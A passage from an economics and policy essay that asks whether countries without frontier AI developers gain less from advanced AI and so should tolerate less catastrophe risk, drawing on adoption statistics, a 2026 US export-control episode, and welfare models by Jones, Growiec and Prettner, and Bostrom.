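Governments may disagree about the probability of catastrophe far more than they differ in exposure. In the example, the host's cutoff for the more capable system is less than five times the other state's, while two governments' estimates of the risk could easily differ tenfold. Governments seldom publish such estimates, so it is hard to tell how far apart they are.

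*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves differing beliefs to future research, but argues that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. It cites a 2023 open letter signed by more than 30,000 people, opinion polls, and the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. Much of this evidence is about whether people take the danger seriously, not specifically about C, the size of the loss if a catastrophe happens. People may have come to think a catastrophe is more likely without thinking it would be any worse.

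States without frontier developers also usually know less about the systems. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 asked AI companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before general release, which gives American officials an early look. Chatham House notes that the restrictions on foreign access also covered AI safety institutes outside the United States, and argues that this weakens the evidence needed to manage a shared crisis. The United Kingdom is better informed than most because its own institute tests frontier models, while Kenya has to rely more on what others publish. If American officials have seen the tests and still let a company proceed, a Kenyan minister might reasonably conclude that the danger is small.

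That inference is weaker if the host has a motive to underestimate the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A government that expects so much from winning has good reason to prefer reassuring evidence. According to Chatham House, the Trump administration has generally favoured deregulation because it fears losing its competitive edge over China. Lobbying reportedly reduced the testing period in the June order from 90 days to 30.

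The host state's motive to underestimate the risk doesn't prove that its estimate is too low, and people within the state disagree. In June 2026 Anthropic, which has inside knowledge of AI and a commercial interest in building it, repeated its calls for a global pause in development. Chatham House describes such a pause as unacceptable to the Trump administration. The administration has acted quickly on some dangers. It restricted Anthropic's models partly out of concern that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might misuse them, according to the South China Morning Post. But that concern was about threats to the United States, and the administration has less reason to look for dangers that would mainly affect other countries. Those countries could test the models themselves, but testing the strongest ones before release requires access that the developer and its host government can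 refuse.

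## How much of the benefit reaches states without frontier developers

Premise 2 is that states without frontier developers receive a much smaller share of the gain from more capable AI. The earlier example used invented gains of 100 per person in the host state and 20 in the other state. The real ratio depends on how much of AI's value developers keep as profit, how many people abroad use the systems, and whether host governments allow that use.

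### How innovators and users divide the gain

A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can charge the old price and keep the saving until competitors copy the method and force the price down. An alchemist who could turn lead into gold would get rich only until others learned how. Gold would then be cheap, and the gain would go to buyers.

*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) estimated how American firms and their customers have divided such gains. Schumpeterian profits are the profits a firm earns from its own innovations. Nordhaus used productivity growth to estimate how fast production costs fell, and prices and profits to estimate who kept the savings. He concluded that firms captured only a minuscule fraction of the value new technology created for society. A 2004 version of the study, covering 1948 to 2001, put the fraction at about 2.2%. Firms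 kept around 7% of the gain at first, and their share then shrank by about a fifth each year.

A 2.2% share matters more if a small population receives all of it. Americans are about 4% of the world's people. Suppose a new system creates value worth 100 for each person on Earth, people everywhere use it equally, and developers keep 2.2% of the total, all of which goes to Americans. Everyone then gets 97.8 as a user, and each American gets another 55 in profit, or about 153 in total. If the host's gain is scaled to 100, as in the earlier example, the gain elsewhere is 64. The other state's risk cutoff is then 6.0% instead of 2.0%, so it would approve the system with a 5% risk.

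The result depends heavily on the developers' share. If they kept 10%, the gain elsewhere would be only 26 and the cutoff would be 2.6%. The other state would oppose the system that carries a 5% risk if developers kept more than about 3.5%.

AI developers might keep a larger share of the benefit than the historical average. Nordhaus's estimate covers the whole American economy outside farming, including many industries in which rivals can copy an improvement cheaply, but only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model. The estimate also counts only profits, while a host state gains from developers' salaries and taxes too. Competition from free Chinese models reduces the developers' share by limiting what American companies can charge for anything those models do nearly as well.

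Estimates of consumer surplus, the amount by which a product's value to its users exceeds what they pay, also suggest that users get most of the gain. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for a month. The average answer was $98, which implied a surplus of about $97 billion in 2024. The main developers' US revenue from these products was about $7 billion that year, so even if all of it had been profit, they would have received less than 7% of the total value. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the surplus at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

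These figures are rough, because people find it hard to price something they use for free. They also cover only Americans, as does the evidence in Smith (2026), *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, which argues that AI's gains reach people who own no part of the industry. Smith compares AI with the internet, citing studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good home connections. This evidence suggests that hosting a developer matters less than the argument assumes, and that being able to use AI matters more, but it doesn't show that a household in Malawi gains as much as one in Ohio.

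### Who uses AI

The broadest data on use come from Microsoft (2026), which estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. Microsoft starts from anonymous records of activity on its own software and adjusts them for differences between countries, such as the mix of devices people own. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is weaker in Russia, Iran and parts of China, so the figures are less reliable for these countries, including China, one of the two host states.

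| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft (2026) describes the gap in AI use between North and South as widening. It is widening in percentage points, but people in richer countries remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in poorer ones throughout the period.

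The United States ranked 21st in the world for AI use in the second quarter of 2026, with 33.0% of working-age people using it, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The rate was 64.3% in Singapore, close to 50% in Ireland, France and Norway, 40.6% in South Korea and 24.7% in Japan. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026), reporting the same data, gives 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates and 13.4% for Thailand.

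Income explains much of the difference. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, an earlier study from 2025, found that the gap widens sharply once a country's output per person falls below $20,000 a year. Fewer than 10% of people used AI in some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia. Nearly four billion people, about half the world, lacked the electricity, internet connection or computing devices that AI requires. Language is another obstacle. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little written material for models to learn from, fewer people used AI than income and internet access would predict.

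If every user gained equally and profits were negligible, these rates could stand in for b, the gain per person. A country where 10% of people use AI would gain 30% as much per person as the United States, and its cutoff would be 2.9%, compared with 9.1% for the United States. Singapore would gain 1.95 times as much per person as the United States, and its cutoff would be 16.3%. On this measure, Singapore should be the most willing of the three to accept a risky new system.

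Use is an imperfect measure of benefit, though. Microsoft counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. People can also benefit from AI without using it, for example by taking a drug that AI helped to discover, and in poor countries the resulting gains in life expectancy could outweigh all the benefits of chatbots. The figures also describe existing AI, whereas a capability limit would deny people only the added benefit of better AI. Even in the United States, AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff study by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026).

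### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models limit how much a country can lose if it has no access to the best systems, because no government can switch off copies that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. CAISI's later test of DeepSeek V4 Pro implied a lag of about eight months.

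A delay of that length only slightly reduces the benefit of most civilian uses. If a new capability were worth 10 a year for ten years, a country that received it eight months late would lose about 7 of the 100. On that reasoning, a state that relied entirely on open models would still have a cutoff of about 8.5%, close to the host's 9.1%.

The calculation does not hold where a model's value depends on what rivals have. A bank using an eight-month-old model to defend itself against criminals with the newest one may lose much more than 7% of the benefit. The average also leaves out differences between tasks. Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier in writing text than in hacking. Running such a model is also expensive. A government in Malawi could download K3 for free and still lack the chips, power and engineers to offer it to the public, so its citizens would probably depend on a foreign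 company to run it.

Open models also affect how much poor countries would lose under a strict limit. Few people in Malawi pay for the newest model, so they would lose almost nothing this year from a limit at today's frontier. But each year's frontier model tends to become the next year's free model, so a limit that held for a decade would eventually reduce what Malawians could use, perhaps substantially.

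### Chips, equipment and shares

Some states without frontier developers earn a great deal from building the infrastructure for AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its 2015–2022 trend. Furman assumes that 75% of the excess goes to imports, based on import shares of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and about 10% for construction. Furman adds that the true overall share could be higher, judging by the trade data.

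Imports therefore absorb about 1% of GDP, or roughly $340 billion a year. Because spending on imports adds nothing to domestic output, Furman estimates that the buildout by itself has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. He uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy and excludes any productivity gains. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

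Future sales could be much larger. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of American investment between 2025 and 2032. About two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus is computing equipment, and the rest is buildings, land and power. Applying Furman's import rates for computers and construction to that split gives about $6.5 trillion in imports over the eight years. That is 63% of the investment, lower than Furman's 75% because buildings and power make up more of the total. Imports would be lower if investors abandoned many of the projects or if American factories replaced some of the foreign suppliers.

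These figures are sales, so they overstate what the exporting countries keep. A server assembled in Taiwan may contain chips designed by Nvidia, an American company whose profit is part of the price. Even so, the amount per person is large, because the money goes mainly to Taiwan and South Korea, which have small populations. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips, which also benefits South Korean memory makers. The increase may also make phones more expensive for buyers in countries such as Kenya.

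Foreign shareholders receive some of the developers' own profits. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in most large listed companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Japan's SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, and state investors from Singapore and the Gulf have bought into American AI companies. The sums can matter for a small country. In the example with a 2.2% profit share, each American received 55 in profit. If Norway's fund held 1% of the developers, each Norwegian would receive about 32.

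According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and their combined value has more than tripled. Foreign shareholders have gained from that rise and would lose money if share prices fell, so they, like the chip suppliers, have a financial reason to oppose a limit that slowed the buildout, whatever they think of the danger.

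### The access cut-off of June 2026

Foreign users can benefit from American models only while the US government allows it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, its most powerful public model. It planned to offer Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to invited institutions for cybersecurity work. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another company then claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or bypass its safeguards, and the administration tried and failed to make Anthropic pause the release.

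On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to supply either model outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* describes this requirement as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to sort customers by nationality on a shared cloud service.

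The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let selected users regain access to Mythos 5 but kept the controls on Fable 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Four days later Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release.

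OpenAI's newest model met a similar obstacle. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company gave GPT-5.6 to only around 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was complying with a government request but didn't want such a process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including "global partners". Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reports that the Commerce Department approved a wider release after more tests, and that OpenAI started extending the preview to other countries. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) dates the public launch to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

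The direct loss to foreign users was small. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and Americans lost access too. Customers abroad could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models. They may even have been slightly safer, since criminals couldn't use the two models either.

The episode lowered the expected value of future access. The state that gains 64 from a new system when developers keep 2.2% of the value would expect to gain only 32 if it saw an even chance that the host would permanently cut off its access. Losing access wouldn't protect it from an AI system that escapes control in California, so the highest risk of catastrophe it would accept would fall from 6.0% to 3.1%. It would then oppose the system with a 5% risk, although neither the system nor the size of a catastrophe had changed.

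The likelihood of a lasting cut-off is uncertain. The government reversed both restrictions within weeks, and American companies lose foreign customers when it blocks access from abroad. But an official told Axios that Anthropic's model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which suggests that foreign users' losses were not the main consideration. More dangerous models would give officials a stronger reason to restrict access again.

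### Four scenarios for the frontier premium

The value of access to the best AI systems depends on what a country could use instead. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between these systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They combine this premium with the speed of AI progress to produce four scenarios for middle powers.

| Scenario | Speed of progress | Frontier premium | Gap in benefits between host and other states |
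|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Largest, especially if the host restricts access |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Considerable, but slower to grow |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Depends on how quickly each economy adapts |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Smallest |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. More computing power greatly improves the systems, and the United States keeps its lead in chips partly by enforcing export controls. Developers also learn to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The gap between American and Chinese models grows, and the US government has the motive and the ability to keep the best systems from foreigners. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the restrictions of June 2026 as an early sign of this world.

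The asymmetry is largest in Chokepoint World. The invented gains of 100 for the host and 20 for another country roughly describe that world when the host has denied the other country access, which gives that country a cutoff of 2.0%. If the frontier premium were small, the same country might gain 80 from open models, and its cutoff would be 7.4%. Fast progress also gives governments less time to find out whether a new system is safe, so the probability of catastrophe may be highest in the world where excluded states gain least.

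A large premium with slow progress would give excluded states more time to catch up or bargain for access. With a small premium and fast progress, nearly everyone could obtain powerful AI, and how much each country gained would depend on how well it used it. Singapore might do better than the United States, while a country with poor electricity and few programmers would do badly even if every model were free. The cheap models that spread the gains would also be available to criminals, so a small premium weakens premise 2 without making the world safer.

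Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the two variables are not fully independent. Developers that improve their models by using ever more computing power may move both faster and further ahead. The premium can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If progress doubles in speed, a model that is still eight months behind lacks twice as much improvement. In late 2026, progress is fast and the best open models lag by months, which puts most civilian uses nearer to Transform or Die. Cybersecurity looks more like Chokepoint World, because the gap is wider and governments have already restricted access.

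If a capability limit held the frontier in place, open models would catch up with it and the premium would shrink. A state in Chokepoint World could therefore want a limit to stop the host pulling further ahead, even if it thought the risk of catastrophe was low.

### Income that leaves the country

So far the benefit has been smaller in some countries than in others but still positive. Leicht suggests it could become negative for some, because AI may move revenue from a country's workers to American laboratories, and a middle power has few ways to recover it. A government that hosts the laboratories can tax them and pay the workers who lost their jobs. Leicht considers 3% differences in growth between rich countries almost a joke, but thinks differences of 10% or more become an existential matter.

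A country can lose more than it gains from a foreign AI service if the workers the service replaces don't find new jobs that pay enough. Suppose a Portuguese firm replaces 100 accountants, who cost $3 million a year in total, with an American AI service that costs $1 million. The firm and its Portuguese customers are $2 million a year better off. If the accountants all find new jobs at the same pay, Portugal gains $2 million. If none of them finds work, they lose $3 million and Portugal is $1 million worse off, which is the fee it pays the American company. Portugal breaks even if the accountants' new jobs pay a third of what they earned before.

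In the United States, the same substitution leaves the fee inside the country. Even if none of the accountants found other work, their lost wages would go to the firm as savings and to the developer as revenue, apart from whatever the developer spent on foreign equipment. Congress could tax both and compensate the accountants in full.

Countries that export office work are in a worse position than Portugal. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the bank keeps the savings and the developer collects a fee, while the Philippines loses the wages unless the staff find other work. India, with its large software and outsourcing industry, faces a similar problem on a bigger scale, although Indian programmers can also use AI to sell more or better software.

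Leicht may underrate what governments can tax. Portugal can tax the firm's extra $2 million or charge value-added tax on the AI service, even though it can't tax the developer's profits in California. Taxes aimed at American technology companies are riskier. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

There is also little sign yet of losses on this scale. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on the American labour market were small and somewhat mixed, and the United States is ahead of most countries in building, selling and using AI. Leicht's warning is about systems much more capable than those now in use, and a capability limit would restrict those same systems.

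If b did become negative, there would be no risk cutoff. A country that expected to lose from the system even when everything went well would oppose it at any level of risk, including zero. It would want a strict limit to protect jobs and income, so no one could infer from its position how it judged the danger of catastrophe.

### Where the premise holds

Premise 2 is weakest for the chip suppliers. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands earn money from the AI race whether or not they win it, and South Koreans also use AI more than Americans do. The three countries' gain per person from the next generation of systems could be as large as that of a country that hosts frontier developers, at least while the buildout lasts.

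The premise is also weak for rich countries that use AI heavily, such as Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, France and Norway, so long as their access continues. They receive few of the developers' profits, apart from what their investment funds earn on shares, but their people use AI more than Americans do. The premise would become true of them in Chokepoint World if the United States kept the best models for itself, and the events of June 2026 give them some reason to plan for that. Japan and Germany have broad economies that could make good use of AI, but Japan has so far gained less because it uses AI less.

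The premise of asymmetric exposure is likely to hold for countries that sell office work abroad, such as India and the Philippines, if AI replaces that work faster than new jobs appear. These countries are the most likely to lose on balance, even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

If benefit is measured by use, the asymmetry already exists for poor importers such as Malawi. Fewer people there can use AI, the country sells nothing to the data centres, and its government has no stake in the developers. But this measure treats every use as equally valuable, and a reliable diagnosis may be worth far more in a district without a doctor than in Boston.

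## How income, life expectancy and discounting change the acceptable risk

The examples so far have set each person's loss from extinction at 1,000, in both rich and poor countries. This reflects premise 3, which would be false if poor people were willing to accept much more danger for extra income. In that case, a state that gains little from AI could still have a higher risk cutoff than a host state.

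### What a year of life is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighed faster economic growth from AI against a chance that AI kills everyone. To compare them, he needed a dollar value for life. Americans typically act as if preventing one death were worth about $10 million. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to about $250,000 per year of life, or about six times the roughly $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

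In general, the value of a year of life relative to consumption is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is a person's welfare from a year of life at consumption c, on a scale where death is zero, and u′(c) is the extra welfare from one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) turns welfare into dollars, and then dividing by c turns those dollars into years of consumption.

Welfare itself follows a standard formula:

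u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones sets it so that v is 6 at American consumption. The curvature γ determines how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, log c replaces the second term (log utility), and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and welfare never rises above ū.

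At any γ of 1 or more, v rises with income, because richer people get less from an extra dollar and more from an extra year of life. With log utility (γ = 1), consumption would have to grow 55-fold to raise v from 6 to 10, while at γ = 2 an increase of 57% is enough. In a country with a third of American consumption, a year of life is worth 4.9 years of local consumption with log utility, but only 1.3 at γ = 2.

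In Jones's simplest model, each further year of using AI adds to growth and carries some chance of extinction. Another year is worth it if growth divided by the chance of extinction is greater than v. If AI brings growth of 10% a year at a 1% annual risk, the ratio is 10. For Americans v is now 6, so they should go ahead until they are rich enough for it to reach 10. With log utility this takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of one in three. At γ = 2 it takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so they shouldn't start.

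### The cutoff in Jones's fuller model

In the fuller model the danger comes once, when people first switch the AI on. If they survive, consumption grows faster from then on. Total welfare over all future years is

U = ū/r + [c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)] × 1/(r + (γ−1)g)

where c is consumption at the start, g is the growth rate and r is the effective discount rate. Jones sets r at 2%, of which one point reflects a 1% yearly death rate and the other reflects impatience less the birth rate. Going ahead pays if the risk is below

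1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

This is the earlier cutoff b/(b + h), where the gain b is the rise in welfare and the loss h is the whole value of life without AI.

For an American at γ = 2, with American consumption set to 1, ū is 7. Total welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325, with ordinary growth of 2%, and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7, with growth of 10%. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Growing five times as fast forever raises total welfare by only about 5%, because at this γ ordinary growth would eventually provide most of what consumption can add to a life.

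Jones also considers AI that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and AI that immediately provides unlimited consumption.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The acceptable risk depends more on the choice of γ than on how rich AI makes people. At γ = 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%.

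In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a similar question for a hypothetical planner who acts for all of humanity. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. With log utility, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. The limit falls to 0.28% at γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% at γ = 2. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have publicly estimated the chance of disaster at around 10% to 25%.

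In both studies, higher curvature of utility makes people much more cautious, but the lowest acceptable risks in Growiec and Prettner result from the scale on which they measure welfare. Their results imply that a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption with log utility, about 430 at γ = 1.5, and more than 40,000 at γ = 2. People pay nowhere near that much for safety. Jones starts from what Americans do pay, so his cutoffs are a better guide to how much risk is acceptable.

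### A richer country and a poorer one

Jones remarks that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to take "gambles with their lives" to reach much higher living standards, though he doesn't calculate cutoffs for separate countries. His remark assumes that these people would get the higher living standards, but under premise 2 much of the gain stays in the host state.

The table below uses his equation to weigh the two effects against each other. It assumes that AI raises growth in the host state from 2% to 10%, but only from 2% to 4% in a country with a third of American consumption, or about $13,000 per person. The last column shows what would happen if the poorer country gained as much growth as the host.

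| Curvature (γ) | Host state, 10% growth | Poorer country, 4% growth | Poorer country, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 36% | 14% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 9.2% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 8.3% | 15.4% |

With log utility, the argument from asymmetric exposure holds, since the poorer country's cutoff is less than half the host's. At γ = 2, the argument reverses. The poorer country's total welfare is 275 without AI and 300 with it, so its cutoff is 8.3%. If the risk were 6%, the poorer country should want to go ahead and the host should want to stop, even though AI raises the host's growth by eight percentage points and the poorer country's by only two.

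The two cutoffs are equal when γ is about 1.6, close to the value of 1.5 that Growiec and Prettner prefer. Near that value, income almost exactly offsets the smaller gain, and the two countries have little reason to disagree about limits. At γ = 2, AI would only have to raise the poorer country's growth from 2% to 2.9% for that country to match the host's tolerance for risk. With log utility, AI would have to raise it to 8.7%.

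### Whether the model works at low incomes

The reversal depends on a year of life being worth only 1.3 years of consumption in the poorer country. That number comes from extrapolating an American estimate to a lower income, not from data collected in the poorer country. If γ stays at 2 but a year of life is worth six years of local consumption, as it is in the United States, the poorer country's cutoff drops to 2.5% and the argument holds. The argument reverses only if a year of life is worth less than about 2.75 years of local consumption.

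Economists who lack local data commonly assume that people with 1% less income will pay 1% to 1.5% less to prevent a death. On that assumption, a year of life in the poorer country is worth between 3.5 and 6 years of local consumption, and the cutoff is between 2.5% and 4.0%. At γ = 2, the curve implies that willingness to pay falls much faster, by an average of about 2.4% for each 1% of income. The common assumption is also rough, but it is based on behaviour in more than one country. The argument therefore probably holds for a country at a third of American income, although the gap between that country's cutoff and the host's 4.9% may be small.

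The curve fails for poorer countries. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth less than a year's consumption for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year. This makes little sense, because a person must be alive to consume anything, so a year of life should be worth at least that year's consumption. Below about $5,700, the value of a year of life is negative, and extinction would be an improvement under the equation. Jones notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries, so these countries are far below both thresholds. People in Malawi plainly want to live, so the curve must be wrong at such low levels of consumption.

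Log utility avoids the problem. At a fiftieth of American consumption, a year of life is still worth about two years of consumption. A country that poor, with growth rising from 2% to 4%, would have a cutoff of about 24%, compared with 36% for the host. The poorest countries would then accept more risk than the country at a third of American income, as Jones expected, but less than the host.

### Who gets the cures

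Longer life changes the acceptable risk more than higher income does. Extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, but as Jones points out, a lower death rate is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because people accept some chance of dying now in return for a smaller chance of dying in every later year. This is why halving the death rate raises the American cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%.

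If AI halves the death rate in both countries of the illustration, the cutoffs at γ = 2 are 29% for the host and 33% for the poorer country. Both would then accept a very large risk, and the asymmetry in growth would hardly matter. If only the host gets the cures, the poorer country's cutoff stays at 8.3% and the reversal disappears. The host would accept any risk between 8.3% and 29% and the poorer country would reject it, as the argument predicts. If the poorer country's death rate falls by a quarter instead of half, its cutoff is about 21%.

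A delay lowers the cutoff less. If the full fall in the death rate reaches the poorer country 20 years late, its cutoff is still 27%, so a lag like the 17 months that COVID-19 vaccines took to reach low-income countries would make almost no difference. The cutoff would fall much more if the country could never afford a cure or lacked the hospitals needed to provide it. A government deciding how much AI risk to accept should therefore care more about whether a drug will ever reach people outside the capital than about how soon it arrives in the country.

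### Discounting

The effect of impatience on the acceptable risk depends on when the reward arrives and whether its value has a ceiling, so impatient people would not always take a bigger gamble for a quick reward. The table shows the effect of raising the effective discount rate from 2% to 5% in Jones's model. In every row, the risk of extinction comes at the start, even where the benefits are delayed.

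| Benefit from AI | Cutoff at 2% | Cutoff at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| United States, unlimited consumption at once (γ = 2) | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| United States, unlimited consumption after 20 years (γ = 2) | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| United States, 10% growth at once (log utility) | 36% | 20% |
| Poorer country, 4% growth at once (γ = 2) | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Poorer country, 4% growth after 20 years (γ = 2) | 3.9% | 2.4% |

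A higher discount rate raises the acceptable risk of extinction if unlimited consumption arrives immediately. Extinction takes away the whole future, while the gain from immediate riches is largest in the early years, before ordinary growth would have made people rich anyway. Discounting the distant future more heavily therefore reduces the loss by more than the gain. If the riches arrive after 20 years, a higher discount rate also reduces their value substantially, and the acceptable risk falls. The effect changes direction at a delay of about 13 years.

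Log utility puts no ceiling on welfare, so much of the gain from fast growth lies far in the future. A higher discount rate therefore lowers the acceptable risk even without a delay. Growiec and Prettner found the same effect in their model, where a planner offered 30% growth accepts a 69% chance of immediate extinction at a discount rate of 1% a year, but only 34% at 5%.

Delay can also push the poorer country's cutoff below the host's. If the poorer country's extra growth starts 20 years late, its cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 8.3% to 3.9%, compared with 4.9% for the host. A delay of more than about 14 years is enough to do this, even if the country values life the same way as before. Open models now lag the frontier by months, but electricity, trained workers and new industries may take decades to arrive.

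#### Discount rates in rich and poor countries

Surveys suggest that people in poorer countries are generally less willing to wait for money, but this may not mean they care less about surviving into the future. The Global Preferences Survey questioned about 80,000 people in 76 countries, partly by asking them to choose between money today and a larger sum in a year. Western Europeans and North Americans were among the most patient. Someone who needs to buy food this week, or who doubts that the later payment will come, has good reason to take the money now, however much they care about being alive in 2050.

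Official discount rates also differ. For two decades the British Treasury told officials to discount most future benefits at 3.5% a year, while the Asian Development Bank has generally required its projects to return at least 9%. Much of this difference reflects scarce capital and faster expected growth in Asia. Both matter when deciding whether to build a dam, but r should include only pure impatience, births and deaths, because γ already allows for people being richer later. Poor countries have more births, and in Jones's equation population growth of 2% a year lowers the effective rate by two percentage points if the government gives future citizens equal weight. The evidence therefore gives little reason to use a much higher r for a poor country than for a rich one.

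*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a study of how danger affects patience, distinguishes two reasons for putting less weight on the future: a person may die, or everyone may die. It points out that people can partly protect themselves against the first by having children, who live on after them, but nothing similar protects them against extinction. Parents in poor and rich countries alike might therefore accept a danger to themselves that they would refuse for the whole species. Jones's equation ignores this difference and treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree. Allowing for their view would lower every cutoff in this section.

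#### Politicians' horizons

Governments may look less far ahead than the people they represent. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on disaster preparation. A politician who wants to win the next election therefore has reason to neglect preparation, even though they estimated that each dollar spent on it saved about $15 in later damage.

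A short horizon can make a government either less or more willing to accept AI risk. A leader who expects to leave office in five years gains little from growth that begins in 20, and so has little reason to run even a small risk of immediate disaster for it. But if the disaster would come later, an impatient leader may welcome systems that make people richer first. Growiec and Prettner calculated how far off extinction would have to be for their planner to prefer AI to ordinary growth, even if AI made extinction certain. With log utility and 30% growth, a planner who discounts at 1% would accept AI only if humanity had at least 85 years left. At 5%, 30 years would be enough. The temptation is stronger in host states because they receive the money first.

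### Bostrom's case for earlier superintelligence

Bostrom's earlier work with Dafoe and Flynn stressed the risk that superintelligence would impose on people who had no part in it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, however, Bostrom (2026) argues for accepting a good deal of that risk. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them, including ageing.

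His first model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If ageing no longer raised the death rate, and everyone kept the low rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching raises expected lifespan as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The answer is any x below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. These figures are much higher than Jones's because Bostrom at first counts a year in the distant future as equal to a year now, and because his lifespans are so much longer.

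The choice is rarely between now and never, and most capability limits would only delay superintelligence. Bostrom therefore also asks how long people should wait for safety research to reduce the danger. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, p the risk of launching today and s the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, the best delay in years is

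(1/s) × ln[ p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the result is negative, people should launch at once.

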